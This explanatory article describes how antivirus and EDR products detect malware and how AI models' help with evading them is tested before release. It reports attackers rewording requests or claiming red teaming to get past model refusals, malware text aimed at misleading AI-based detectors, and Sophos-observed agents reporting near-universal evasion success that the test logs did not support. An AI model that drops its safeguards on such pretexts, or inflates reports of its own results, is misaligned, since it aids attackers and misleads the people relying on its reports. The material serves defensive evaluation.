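# AI models and antivirus evasion: how the capability is tested before release

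## How antivirus software detects malicious programs

Antivirus software identifies and blocks malicious programs on a computer. The name dates from the 1980s, when viruses were the main worry, but people now use it for all products that protect individual machines, or endpoints, against threats such as ransomware and spyware. A related product, endpoint detection and response (EDR), records what programs do on a computer, raises alerts on suspicious behaviour and lets defenders respond. Attackers have always tried to evade both. AI models can now write software and operate a computer through many steps, so the companies that build them, and the governments that monitor those companies, want to know how much, if at all, a model can help someone produce attacks that protective software misses. Interpreting the answers requires knowing how the software detects malicious programs, because each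 detection method has its own gaps.

### One file, from arrival to verdict

At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a malicious website tricked a user in St Petersburg into downloading a file named FlashUtil.exe. The file was new ransomware, a program that locks up the victim's files and demands payment, disguised as an update for the browser plug-in Flash. The press soon named it Bad Rabbit. The user's machine ran Windows Defender Antivirus, and Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) traces how the product handled the file. Because this is a vendor's own account of one case, it shows how the product's layers of detection fit together but not how often they fail.

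The oldest layer of detection is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, such as a distinctive run of bytes or a hash (a short code computed from the whole file, which changes if any part of the file changes). The scanner compares each file with its list of signatures. This is quick and rarely flags a harmless program, but it depends on somebody having seen the malware before, and FlashUtil.exe was new. According to Microsoft, most modern malware is polymorphic, meaning that it constantly changes form, and a new variant takes over as soon as a vendor has identified the last one. Heuristic rules are slightly more flexible than signatures because they look for features that resemble those of known malware instead of an exact match.

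Machine-learning classifiers are the main modern form of static detection, which means judging a file by its contents without running it. The vendor turns each file into a long list of features (Microsoft cites thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands) and trains a model on them to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. The model usually outputs a score. Small models on the user's computer examine a file first, and Microsoft builds many of these to handle one file type each, choosing types that malware authors often abuse. Larger models run on the vendor's cloud servers.

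The local scan flagged FlashUtil.exe as suspicious and sent a query to the cloud. Several models there examined the file's metadata and also flagged it, but not strongly enough to block it. Defender then locked the file, uploaded it and waited for a result. Within seconds, a neural network processed the file itself and correctly classified it as malware, with a probability of 81.6%. Because the default setting required 90%, Defender let the ransomware run.

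In principle, static detection misses anything that the surface of a file doesn't reveal. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026), which compares malware analysis with the testing of AI systems, describes how malware writers first targeted static detectors with obfuscation, packing and other techniques that change a program's appearance but not its behaviour. Some of these ideas go back to the 1980s.

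One remedy is to run the program where it can do no harm. An emulator imitates a computer in software, so that a packed program unpacks itself and reveals some of its behavior. A sandbox is an isolated machine that actually runs the file, which Microsoft calls detonation. The sandbox records network connections, changes to system settings, files created or deleted, and interference with other programs. A classifier then scores these observations together with the static features. For Bad Rabbit, detonation raised the score from 81.6% to 90.7%. Defender blocked the same file when a user in Ukraine downloaded it at 11:31, fourteen minutes after the first encounter, but nine customers had already fallen victim.

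A sandbox shows only how a program behaves in one run and one environment. Aonzo and colleagues describe malware that looks for signs of an analysis environment and, if it finds them, crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program, so that its malicious behaviour appears only on a victim's machine. Defenders respond by making their sandboxes more realistic, and malware authors then improve their checks. They say the basic ideas have hardly changed in decades, though the implementations on both sides keep improving.

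Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does while running on the user's own machine, where malware must eventually act to be useful to its author. Microsoft's later documentation lists an engine that checks sequences of actions against fixed rules, and cloud models that examine suspicious sequences along with all the related processes. According to an older Microsoft post, more than 500 attack techniques trigger this kind of analysis. Memory scanning also examines running programs, because code that is unreadable in the file may be readable in memory.

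This layer comes late, so some damage may occur before it reaches a verdict. It also has to deal with ambiguous actions. Aonzo and colleagues give two examples: a scheduled task may keep malware running after a restart or may be ordinary automation, and an upload to a cloud folder may be theft or a backup. Better sensors will not remove this ambiguity, because even a complete recording of a program's actions can leave its purpose unclear.

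Reputation services judge a file by its history. They check whether its hash has been seen before and which website or email address it came from. Once Defender had classified Bad Rabbit as malicious, it needed only the file's hash to protect the next customer. Reputation gives little protection to the first victims of a new file, because the file has no history yet, and a file built for a single target may never acquire one.

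Human analysts are the last stage of detection. They write detection rules, study unusual cases and can weigh context that a classifier lacks, such as the fact that nobody in the accounts department has a reason to run an administrator's tool at three in the morning. When they miss threats, it is mostly because they lack time. Microsoft says that its antivirus blocks five billion threats a month, and people can examine only a small fraction of that number. The company sells review by analysts as a separate service. It advises customers who stage practice attacks on themselves to run one test without analysts and another with them. This is sensible because customers cannot tell from a mixed test whether the software or the analysts stopped the attack.

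Antivirus software runs its layers of checks in order of how much time and computing power they need. Fast local checks resolve the vast majority of cases, and only the uncertain ones go on to slower checks. Some defenders now add detectors built on language models, which are placed in the same order.

### Where to set the cut-off

Microsoft concedes that a lower cut-off could have protected Bad Rabbit's first victim. The 90% cut-off is meant to limit false positives, which are harmless programs flagged as malicious. A company whose antivirus deletes its payroll program may be as badly off as one with an infection, and harmless files far outnumber malicious ones.

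Suppose a vendor's customers encounter 10 million new harmless files and 10,000 new malicious ones in a day. The classifier scores every file, and the vendor chooses the score at which the software blocks a file.

| Cut-off | Malicious files blocked | Malicious files missed | Harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 (0.001%) |
| 90% | 9,500 | 500 | 1,000 (0.01%) |
| 50% | 9,900 | 100 | 100,000 (1%) |

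Lowering the setting from 99% to 90% is worthwhile because the software stops 1,500 more malicious files and wrongly blocks only 900 more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 50% stops another 400 malicious files but wrongly blocks another 99,000 harmless ones, or about 250 for each extra malicious file stopped. At the 50% setting, the classifier correctly classifies 99% of malicious files and 99% of harmless ones, but about nine in ten of the files it blocks are harmless, so customers would switch it off within the week.

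In general, if there are *m* malicious and *h* harmless files, and the software blocks a share *t* of the malicious and a share *f* of the harmless, then the malicious share of everything blocked is

*tm* / (*tm* + *fh*).

If there are a thousand harmless files for each malicious one, the false positive rate *f* must be below roughly 0.1% for at least half of the blocked files to be malicious. This is why vendors keep *f* very low, even though they miss more malware as a result, and why testing laboratories count false alarms as well as detections. Microsoft also offers more aggressive settings for organisations that will accept more false positives.

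A malicious file only has to score below the cut-off to evade detection, even if it does not look harmless. The vendor cannot lower the cut-off very far to catch such files.

### Blocking, alerting and responding

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software keeps recording activity after a program starts, whereas older antivirus in its simplest form only decides whether a file may run. For example, EDR might record a script starting, a program reading stored passwords some minutes later, and the machine then contacting an unfamiliar server. Each event is too common to block, but the sequence is suspicious enough to justify alerting a person. Defenders can also use the record to find out how an intruder got in and which other machines show the same traces, and they can respond remotely, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network.

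Antivirus and EDR products now overlap, so the distinction between them is less clear on the market than in theory. *SafeGuard* (2026), which presents a simple protection tool for organisations that find commercial EDR too expensive or too complex, describes commercial platforms as combining signature, heuristic and behavioural detection with real-time monitoring and remote response. The paper bases its comparison on published descriptions and does not test any commercial product. Microsoft feeds detections from its antivirus engines into its EDR.

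With EDR, "the software detected it" can mean either that the software blocked the program or that it only raised an alert. Blocking stops the program without further action. After an alert, the attack continues until a person or an automatic rule responds, for example by isolating the machine, ending the process or changing the stolen passwords.

An intrusion into a US federal agency in 2024 shows that security software can detect an attack without staff acting on it. CISA, the US government's agency for cyber defence, was called in after the victim's EDR raised alerts. Its advisory of September 2025 said the agency had not reviewed such alerts continuously. The security company Anvilogic quotes the dates from the advisory. The intruders got in on 11 July through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing map data. On 15 July the EDR detected one of their tools on that server and raised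 an alert, but the staff did not see it. The activity went unnoticed for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* dates the break-in at a second server to 24 July, nine days after the missed alert. One of the agency's public web servers had no endpoint protection.

An evaluator who counts alerts would score that intrusion as caught on the fifth day, while one who counts responses would score it as a success for the attackers until August. Both methods are valid, but a published evasion rate means little unless readers know which one the evaluator used.

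### Why no detector can be perfect

A proof from the 1980s shows that no detector, however good, can do away with these compromises. Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. He had demonstrated a working example to a university seminar in November 1983. In the paper, he also examined whether a program could tell viruses from everything else.

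No detector can correctly determine whether every possible program is a virus. If such a detector, D, existed, it would always finish running and report "virus" exactly when a program was a virus. A program C could then contain a copy of D and start by running it on C itself. If D reported "virus", C would stop without doing anything, so D would have flagged a harmless program. If D reported "not a virus", C would infect another program, so D would have missed a real virus.

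Cohen's argument reaches the same contradiction if infection is replaced with another behavior, such as stealing a file, so the result also applies to malware that never copies itself. A similar construction shows that no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent versions of each other, which is directly relevant to malware that keeps changing form.

Detecting viruses by their behaviour has the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does this only on particular inputs. To catch the viral use precisely, a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had already proved impossible.

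Cohen's theorem does not make virus detection hopeless, as Evans (2017) points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. The program C is contrived to contradict one particular detector, D, and Cohen says that any given virus can be caught by some detection scheme. However, any given scheme can also be evaded by some virus. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's theorem with a later, more troubling one, which shows that there are viruses no error-free detector can catch. Both results concern detectors that never err. Real products work somewhere between flagging every program, which misses no virus, and flagging nothing, which raises no false alarms. The theorems do not establish how well a detector can do between those extremes.

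Cohen reached a similar practical conclusion. He suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses, and reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. Because an attacker who knows the threshold can design a virus to stay within it, he proposed an adaptive threshold that attackers cannot easily work out.

Evasion is always possible somewhere, so testing whether an AI model can evade antivirus software at all is not very useful. It is more useful to measure how often attempts succeed against a stated set of defences, how much time, skill and money each success takes, and how long it lasts. Bad Rabbit, for example, got past Defender at its default setting for fourteen minutes.

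### Evasion among the stages of an attack

Evasion means achieving a malicious aim while the defences present neither block nor report it. A program does not meet this definition if it gets past every scanner but fails to work, or if it works but sets off an alert, even one that nobody reads.

Security professionals usually use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, to describe where evasion fits in an attack. The catalogue sorts techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's reason for an action. MITRE lists 15 tactics in the Enterprise part, which covers company networks. They start with reconnaissance and end with doing damage. Those in between include gathering resources, getting into the network, running code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, stealing passwords, exploring the network, moving between machines, collecting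 data, controlling the compromised systems and carrying the data off.

Until spring 2026, MITRE's catalogue put everything attackers did to avoid detection under a single tactic, Defense Evasion. An older CISA summary lists both disabling security software and disguising a script under that heading. Version 19 of the catalogue, dated 28 April 2026, split the tactic in two, according to that month's notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Version 20, the current one, still has 15 Enterprise tactics and adds techniques that use AI, according to the October notes in *Updates* (2026).

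Since the split, MITRE's *Stealth* page has covered attackers who blend in with legitimate activity or keep observable signals to a minimum, without modifying any security control. Its *Defense Impairment* page covers attackers who degrade or disable controls and monitoring, so that defenders can no longer see what is happening or trust what they see. Defenders may notice impairment because a sensor suddenly stops reporting, a clue they don't get from a well-hidden program that leaves every sensor running. Stealth kept the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, so the code may refer to a broader category in a report from 2025 than in one from late 2026.

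ATT&CK classifies what attackers try to do, whereas evasion as defined above is an outcome. Stealth techniques often fail, and a new file may get through without them because no vendor has seen it yet. Attackers may also need to hide at any stage of an attack, although ATT&CK lists Stealth and Defense Impairment in the middle. A file that gets past the scanner has avoided detection only at the point where code first runs. An intruder who wants a company's data still has to explore the network, move between machines and carry the data out, and each of those steps gives the EDR more activity to record.

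## How a language model can help attackers avoid detection

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, could help an attacker avoid detection by producing many variants of a program with little effort, revising a program in response to a detector's verdicts, or choosing actions inside a network that are unlikely to be noticed. News reports tend to call all of these uses "AI malware", but each challenges a different layer of detection and replaces a different kind of human work. The evidence is also much better for some than for others.

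### Variants, feedback and quiet actions

Signatures and reputation services both depend on earlier sightings of a file, so a model can help attackers evade them by writing the same tool afresh for each victim. A programmer would otherwise have to rewrite or disguise the tool by hand. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran the script to list the network's users, computers and groups. A placeholder server name left in the code was one of several signs that a model had written it. A signature could not have matched a script that existed in only one copy, but behavioural detection can still catch its actions, which were ordinary reconnaissance.

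A more ambitious use is revising a program in response to a security product's verdicts. An attacker with a copy of the product can run a program against it, see whether the program is flagged, change something and try again. Malware developers have long done this by hand, spending much of their time working out why an attempt failed. A model can read the logs, suggest a cause, write the change and start the next run. This weakens any layer with a stable cut-off, including machine-learning classifiers and behavioural rules. Cohen proposed his adaptive threshold for this kind of situation. A developer can also use the verdicts to train the model itself, as with Dante-7B, which the next section describes.

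An attacker can test an attack only against defences they have access to. A copy of a security product does not include the analysts who watch a particular company's network, or that company's record of normal activity. Testing is also risky when the product is connected to its vendor's cloud, because each failed attempt may give the vendor a sample of the malware.

EDR records sequences of events, so an intruder who is already inside has to pick tools, timing and targets that resemble an administrator's routine. Novices mostly lack the judgement that experienced intruders use to do this. A model that supplied it would make intrusions harder to detect, both for behavioural detection systems and for the human analysts behind them, who already struggle with ambiguous actions. DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* reports that between April and September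 2026 the security company Elastic confirmed 23 cases in which attackers kept their access through legitimate remote-support software. Elastic also found attackers running commands through AI applications that companies had approved. Defenders who block every unusual action by such an application may get more alerts than they can handle.

There is less evidence that models are already good at choosing actions that are hard to detect. OpenAI has attributed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to its own agents. Elastic examined the breach, and the traces included repeated commands seconds apart and an exploit followed by a basic coding error. An agent working at that pace gets a lot done, but it leaves a pattern that a human administrator would not.

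### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools already available. The comparison has to include what criminals can buy, because they have bought ways to evade detection for years. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes two methods that don't require a language model. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, maintains tools that its affiliates (the partners who carry out attacks) can use to disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. The operators of another campaign used a series of shell companies to obtain valid code-signing certificates, which mark software as coming from a verified company, and got a new certificate when an issuer revoked one.

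Suppose an attacker who rents a conventional disguising service gets 30 of 100 programs past a given antivirus product, and the same attacker with a model gets 35 past it. The uplift is 5 percentage points, though 35% might be the figure in a headline. Using an attacker with no tools as the baseline would exaggerate the model's effect for all but the rare attacker who has none.

Criminal markets suggest that this baseline is high. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that sellers on underground forums promised much the same technical abilities from many AI tools as from conventional ones, and priced them in similar ways. These sellers may misjudge or misdescribe their tools. Sophos, a security company that follows these forums, reported in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that some criminals were hiring specialists in writing prompts, while others dismissed AI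 and recommended human skill.

A model could also help attackers without raising their success rate, by reducing the cost, time or skill an attack takes, or by allowing more attacks. The cost advantage is less clear. Google's analysts, quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), count the price of premium models and computing power among the main barriers for attackers. Stolen or resold access, which Sophos has seen on sale, lowers that barrier.

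AI models can help attackers work at a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's summary of research by the security company Acronis, one operator connected more than ten AI models to attack tools, assigned them work through messaging apps and ran operations in several countries at once. It is harder to check whether models also make up for a lack of skill. Sophos thinks that agents lower the barrier to sophisticated attacks, but investigators can seldom tell from an incident what the attacker could have done without the model, and some of the known users are state-backed groups that already had experience with malware.

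Speed has the best evidence, and its value depends on the defenders. Suppose a developer working without a break takes *d* days to make each variant that evades a product, and the vendor catches each variant *L* days after its release. If *L* is smaller than *d*, the attacker has a working variant for a share

*L* / *d*

of the time. With *d* = 14 and *L* = 3, that is about 21%. If a model cuts *d* to 2, the next variant is ready before the vendor catches the last, so the attacker always has one that works, although no single variant is any better than before. But if the vendor catches each variant within 14 minutes, as Microsoft did with Bad Rabbit, the same improvement only raises the share from about 0.07% to about 0.5%. Faster development is therefore most useful against defenders who are slow to learn from new samples.

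### The laboratory that Sophos found

The best-documented case of AI agents revising malware to evade real security products came to light in May 2026, after an unfamiliar device raised alerts for malicious files in a test folder. Sophos published the case in June. Its *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the device as the attacker's, registered under a customer's account, but the company's broader report describes an operation inside the customer's network. The attacker may have registered the device under that account to get a working copy of the Sophos product to test against. If so, the copy reported what it detected to Sophos, as it would for any customer.

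The attacker had set up several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One ran Sophos's EDR, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR and served as a control. If a program worked on the control but failed on a protected machine, the defences had probably stopped it, whereas a program that failed on the control was broken. Sophos also names Microsoft's Windows Defender as a target, but its detailed description of the machines doesn't include one reserved for that product.

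About a dozen AI agents worked in the laboratory. One, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, handled core operations and set rules for the others. Another tested tools against the EDR products, and the rest did tasks such as setting up machines, writing documentation and keeping the operator hidden. The operator used Cursor, a commercial code editor with built-in AI, and told the model that the project was red teaming, meaning practice attacks with the target's permission. Sophos thinks this was probably a way to get around the model's safeguards.

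The agents had instructions to read published security research, extract techniques from it, match them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, try them in the laboratory and report the results. The central program wrapped malicious code in layers of encryption and evasion. The work produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques. The agents saved their results in a version-control system so that each round could build on the one before.

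The agents' first reports listed most attempts as failures. After several rounds, their reports listed almost universal success against the EDR products, but Sophos found that the recorded test output did not clearly support this. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, says that hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false statements, probably explains part of the discrepancy. Sophos has a commercial interest in doubting that anyone beat its product. Still, agents' reports on their own project are weak evidence of its success, and the true success rate remains unknown.

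People also did more of the work than the number of agents might suggest. According to Sophos, the evasion tools were developed in a structured engineering cycle in which AI coordinated tasks and supported experiments, and people reviewed the work. Its analysts found no AI embedded in the malware. The operator also had a separate panel that explored Windows networks and resembled an autonomous agent, but it chose its next steps from a fixed set of branches without using a language model. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers use models to revise programs in response to a detector's verdicts, but it provides very little evidence on whether models can choose actions that are unlikely to be detected.

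Sophos's experienced analysts estimate that the agents cut weeks of manual iteration to days, but they had no human team doing the same job to compare with. The company later connected the operator to ransomware and data theft, and Pilling said that the group, which Sophos has not named, was still attacking organisations around the world. Sophos's chief technology officer writes that the operator used the laboratory's output in those attacks. But a successful ransomware attack does not prove that a module got past the victim's EDR, since the victim may have had no EDR on the relevant machine or may have ignored its alerts.

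### Malware that calls a model

Other attackers have used malware that sends requests to an AI service over the internet while it runs and uses the responses. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five programs with new AI features and marked each as observed in operations or experimental. The February 2026 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* added HONESTCUE, and the May 2026 edition described two programs whose developers had used a model to write part of the code beforehand.

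| Program | Use of AI | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands that collect documents and system information | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine search it for further secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | The program carries text meant to mislead AI-based detectors | Observed in operations |
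| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | A model wrote harmless filler code to hide the malicious part | Attackers used both against Ukrainian organisations |
| PROMPTFLUX | A model rewrites the program's own code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | A model writes the code for the program's next stage | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |

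"Observed in operations" means that attackers used the program on real targets. It does not mean that the program evaded anything.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google observed querying a language model in live operations. It gets its commands from an openly available model instead of storing them in its file, so a static scanner has less to examine. But the program must contact an AI service each time, and Sophos calls that outgoing traffic one of the few reliable ways to detect it.

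PROMPTFLUX is the program most plainly built for evasion, but it is also among the least mature. It was designed to request new code from Google's Gemini model that antivirus software would not recognise, and one version requested a complete rewrite of its own code every hour. But in the samples that Google examined, the developer had switched off the function for replacing the old code, and the malware showed no ability to compromise a device or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. An attacker who relies on a company's model gives that company a chance to interfere, and avoiding this is presumably one attraction of openly available models.

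The HONESTCUE malware requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory, so that stage leaves no file on disk for a scanner to check. A single user submitted several slightly different samples to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. Google thought the user might be testing whether antivirus engines would flag the samples, and judged the malware's author to be one person or a small group with modest technical skill. The security company ESET first took PROMPTLOCK for an active threat, but researchers at New York University had made it as a proof of concept, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains.

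The malware programs CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM are less inventive, but attackers did use them. Both contain long stretches of harmless code that a model wrote to make the malware look ordinary. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in force. In CANFAIL, the model's own comments in the source code identify the blocks that do nothing. This filler may help malware get past a scanner that looks at the whole file, but it may also give antivirus vendors a new pattern to search for.

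Reports of AI agents carrying out attacks themselves have grown more serious over the past year. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. According to Sophos, the agent automated 80–90% of the campaign, making it the closest publicly known case to autonomous operation. Sophos regards the case as an anomaly.

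In the second quarter of 2026, investigators at Google's subsidiary Mandiant examined an attack in which AI agents helped to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker worked from a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses, and the agents switched between addresses and fixed faults without human help. This was a limited way of avoiding detection. In the September report that Help Net Security summarises, Google's analysts said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

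Google Threat Intelligence Group made a stronger claim in the next edition, from November. The subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agentic activity had crossed "a Significant Threshold". Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes one framework from the report that analysed and exploited software flaws without human involvement, which Google associated with activity against French websites. Other frameworks coordinate several agents and adjust their tactics to the results. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but with much greater speed and scale. These cases concern breaking in more than staying hidden, so they provide more evidence on speed than on evasion.

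### How much the defences caught

Sceptics can cite the largest published count, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, in which McBroom (2026) analysed 405 malware samples with some connection to AI for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. About 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the samples were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. The company says its products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. McBroom concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, so behavioural detection and sandboxes still catch it. Kovacs (2026) gives the same conclusion in the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

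Sophos's casework is also a reason for caution about labelling attacks as involving AI. Its response team tagged 86 cases for AI involvement in the twelve months to the end of June 2026, but when Sophos reviewed them individually, it confirmed only 34 as adversarial use of AI.

Detected cases of AI-assisted malware are a biased sample. Suppose 100 AI-assisted malicious programs reach a vendor's customers, and the product blocks 60 and misses 40. If nobody ever identifies the 40, the vendor's records will contain 60 programs, all of them blocked, just as they would if the other 40 had never existed. A perfect detection rate in a vendor's own data is therefore weak evidence about programs that evade detection, although it does show that plenty of AI-assisted malware is ordinary enough to catch.

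Analysts also count malware as AI-written only if it looks AI-written. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), the malware analyst Lindsay Kaye lists tidy comments, uniform log messages and emojis as typical signs. Compiling a program removes the comments, and obfuscation hides much of the rest. Kaye says that in her current job she has not, to her knowledge, reverse-engineered malware written entirely by AI. Such malware may be rare, or it may no longer show these signs by the time it reaches her.

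The Sophos laboratory illustrates the objection. Its agents helped to develop the malware, but analysts found no AI inside the result. A finished module on a victim's machine would probably have looked like any other malware, so it would not have been counted as AI-enabled. Sophos identified the model's role only because the attacker had left the development files on a device it could examine. The company thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can prove. McBroom's finding that AI leaves malware's behaviour unchanged is also weaker here, because each revision is meant to change whatever the detector flagged, which can include the program's behaviour.

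This objection shows that successful attacks could be missing from the record, but not that many are. Incident investigations are a partial check because they often begin with a breach that the defences failed to prevent, so they include some attacks that a product's own list of blocked files would omit. Google draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as its own monitoring, and there too the clearest change is that attackers use familiar methods faster. But even investigators see only the breaches that somebody eventually noticed. Calculating a success rate requires a controlled test, because the evaluator has to know about every attempt, including those that no defence reported.

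## Testing whether AI-written code gets past antivirus software

In the simplest controlled test, a model writes or rewrites a single-file program, a security product examines it, and the evaluator records whether the product flags it. Such tests are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times. But two of them can give very different success rates for the same model, because the result depends on what the evaluator asked the model to do, which product examined the code and what counted as success.

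### From request to verdict

Tests differ in how much work they leave to the model. An evaluator can supply the source code of known malware and ask for a version that looks different, which mainly measures skill at disguise. Or the evaluator can state only a goal and ask for a complete program. This also measures programming skill, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to detection.

The model may also refuse. *LLMalMorph* (2025), which describes a system that rewrites malware with a language model, reports that the model often refused when it recognised malicious code, and that requests were worded to avoid this. A developer needs to know both how often a model refuses and what it can do when it complies. If the evaluator counts refusals as failed attempts, a capable model with strict safeguards gets the same score as an incapable one.

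The model returns code as text, which someone has to turn into a program, and the code often does not compile at first. If an expert repairs it, the result partly reflects the expert's skill, so the evaluator should either forbid repairs or record how long they took. The evaluator must also count attempts that never produce a program, since an attacker would have wasted time on them too.

The evaluator next runs the program on a machine without a security product, as the attacker in the Sophos case did, to check that it works. Breaking a malicious program is an easy way to get it past a scanner, and a broken program may do nothing that behavioural detection could catch. The weakest check is whether the program starts. A better one compares its actions with those of the original, and the strictest is whether it achieved its aim, such as encrypting a set of dummy files.

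A test report should state which detector was used, its version, the date, its settings and whether it could contact its vendor. The settings matter because cut-offs can be adjusted, as in Microsoft's case. Even a complete list of settings may not determine everything the product does. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes leading commercial EDR products as black-box autonomous systems that make their own decisions alongside the operator's rules.

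The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether an alert without a block counts as detection and how long to wait for a verdict. An evaluator who waits a minute will record more evasions than one who waits all day.

### Why a test needs controls

Running the original malware through the same detector on the same day as the rewritten versions helps show how much the model's changes mattered. For example, if a product misses 30 of 50 malicious programs that a model rewrote, but also misses 28 of the 50 originals, the model may have contributed almost nothing to the 60% miss rate.

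The test also needs harmless programs, because a product that flagged every file would give any model an evasion rate of zero but would be unusable. The harmless programs should be written in the same language as the malicious ones, built with the same compiler and packaged the same way, so that they differ only in purpose. If the product flags them almost as often as the malicious ones, it is reacting to how the evaluator built the files, and its verdicts are weak evidence of whether it recognises malicious code.

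Testers measure uplift against conventional tools, including programs that learn to disguise malware. Anderson and colleagues built one in 2018 without a language model. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to alter malicious Windows files until a static classifier no longer flagged them.

Commercial testing laboratories have worked on many of these problems for decades, but to compare antivirus products. AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST collect malware, run the same samples against many products and publish the results so that customers can choose between them. An evaluator of AI instead keeps the product the same and compares malware written by different people or models.

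Much of the antivirus laboratories' practice also applies to testing AI-written code. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, the testers update each product, leave its settings at their defaults, give it unrestricted access to the vendor's cloud and confirm that it works before the test begins. They use at least 100 phishing sites, and at least 100 genuine online banking sites to catch products that block too much.

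The laboratories also work hard to confirm that their malicious samples are malicious. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a set of about 38,000 samples, all of which the company had analysed in its own sandboxes. After the test, vendors could dispute the samples they had missed. They disputed 38, and AV-Comparatives accepted 25 of the objections, even though every disputed file had done something suspicious. Few samples were disputed, but the disputes show that experts can disagree about whether a file is malware even after watching it run. Code that a model has just written has no history that could help resolve such a disagreement.

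### Counting only what works and goes undetected

The functional evasion rate is the share of attempts in which the code both works as intended and goes undetected. If *N* is the number of attempts, *W* the set of outputs that work and *U* the set that the detector misses, then

functional evasion rate = |*W* ∩ *U*| / *N*.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, and the evaluator finds the following.

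| | Undetected | Detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Does not work | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detector missed 20 outputs, but 12 of those were broken, so the functional evasion rate is 8% and not 20%.

An evaluator has to check the same outputs both for whether they work and for whether antivirus software detects them. Suppose a paper reports only that 40% of outputs worked and 20% went undetected. The functional evasion rate, meaning the share that did both, could be anything from 0% (if every undetected output was broken) to 20% (if every one worked). Multiplying the two figures gives 8%, which is correct only if working and broken programs are equally likely to be detected. If the changes that hide a program also tend to break it, the product will be too high.

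A paper could legitimately report two other percentages from the same table. The detector missed 8 of the 40 working programs, or 20%, which is the figure a defender would want. Of the 20 undetected programs, 8 worked, or 40%, which shows how much of the apparent evasion was real. All three figures describe the same test, so a reader needs to know what each one is a percentage of.

A model's functional evasion rate can rise without the model getting better at hiding code. Suppose the next version writes working programs in 80 of 100 attempts instead of 40, and the detector still misses a fifth of them. The rate doubles from 8% to 16% only because the model programs better. The attacker benefits either way, but to understand the change, a developer would want the share of working code as well as the functional evasion rate.

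### Scanning with many engines or running one product

The cheapest detector is a multi-engine service such as VirusTotal, which returns dozens of verdicts within minutes. Academic researchers use it heavily, although VirusTotal discourages using it to compare products. Its page *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis and firewall. AV-Comparatives makes the same objection and adds that the engines often have no connection to the vendor's cloud, so an installed product might catch a file that the same vendor's engine missed on a multi-engine service.

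The error can also go the other way, because an engine may flag a file on VirusTotal that would get past the version customers have installed. According to VirusTotal, vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, with more aggressive heuristics or signatures they are still testing. The abstract of *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* says that the reliability of the online verdicts, compared with those of the desktop products, is poorly understood.

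To combine verdicts from 70 engines, some researchers count a file as evasive only if no engine flags it, and others report the share of engines that flag it. Neither figure is the chance of getting past a particular victim's defences, because most victims run one product, and a file that 30 engines flag may still pass that one. A single flag among 70 may also be a false positive, a possibility that VirusTotal's *How it works* mentions.

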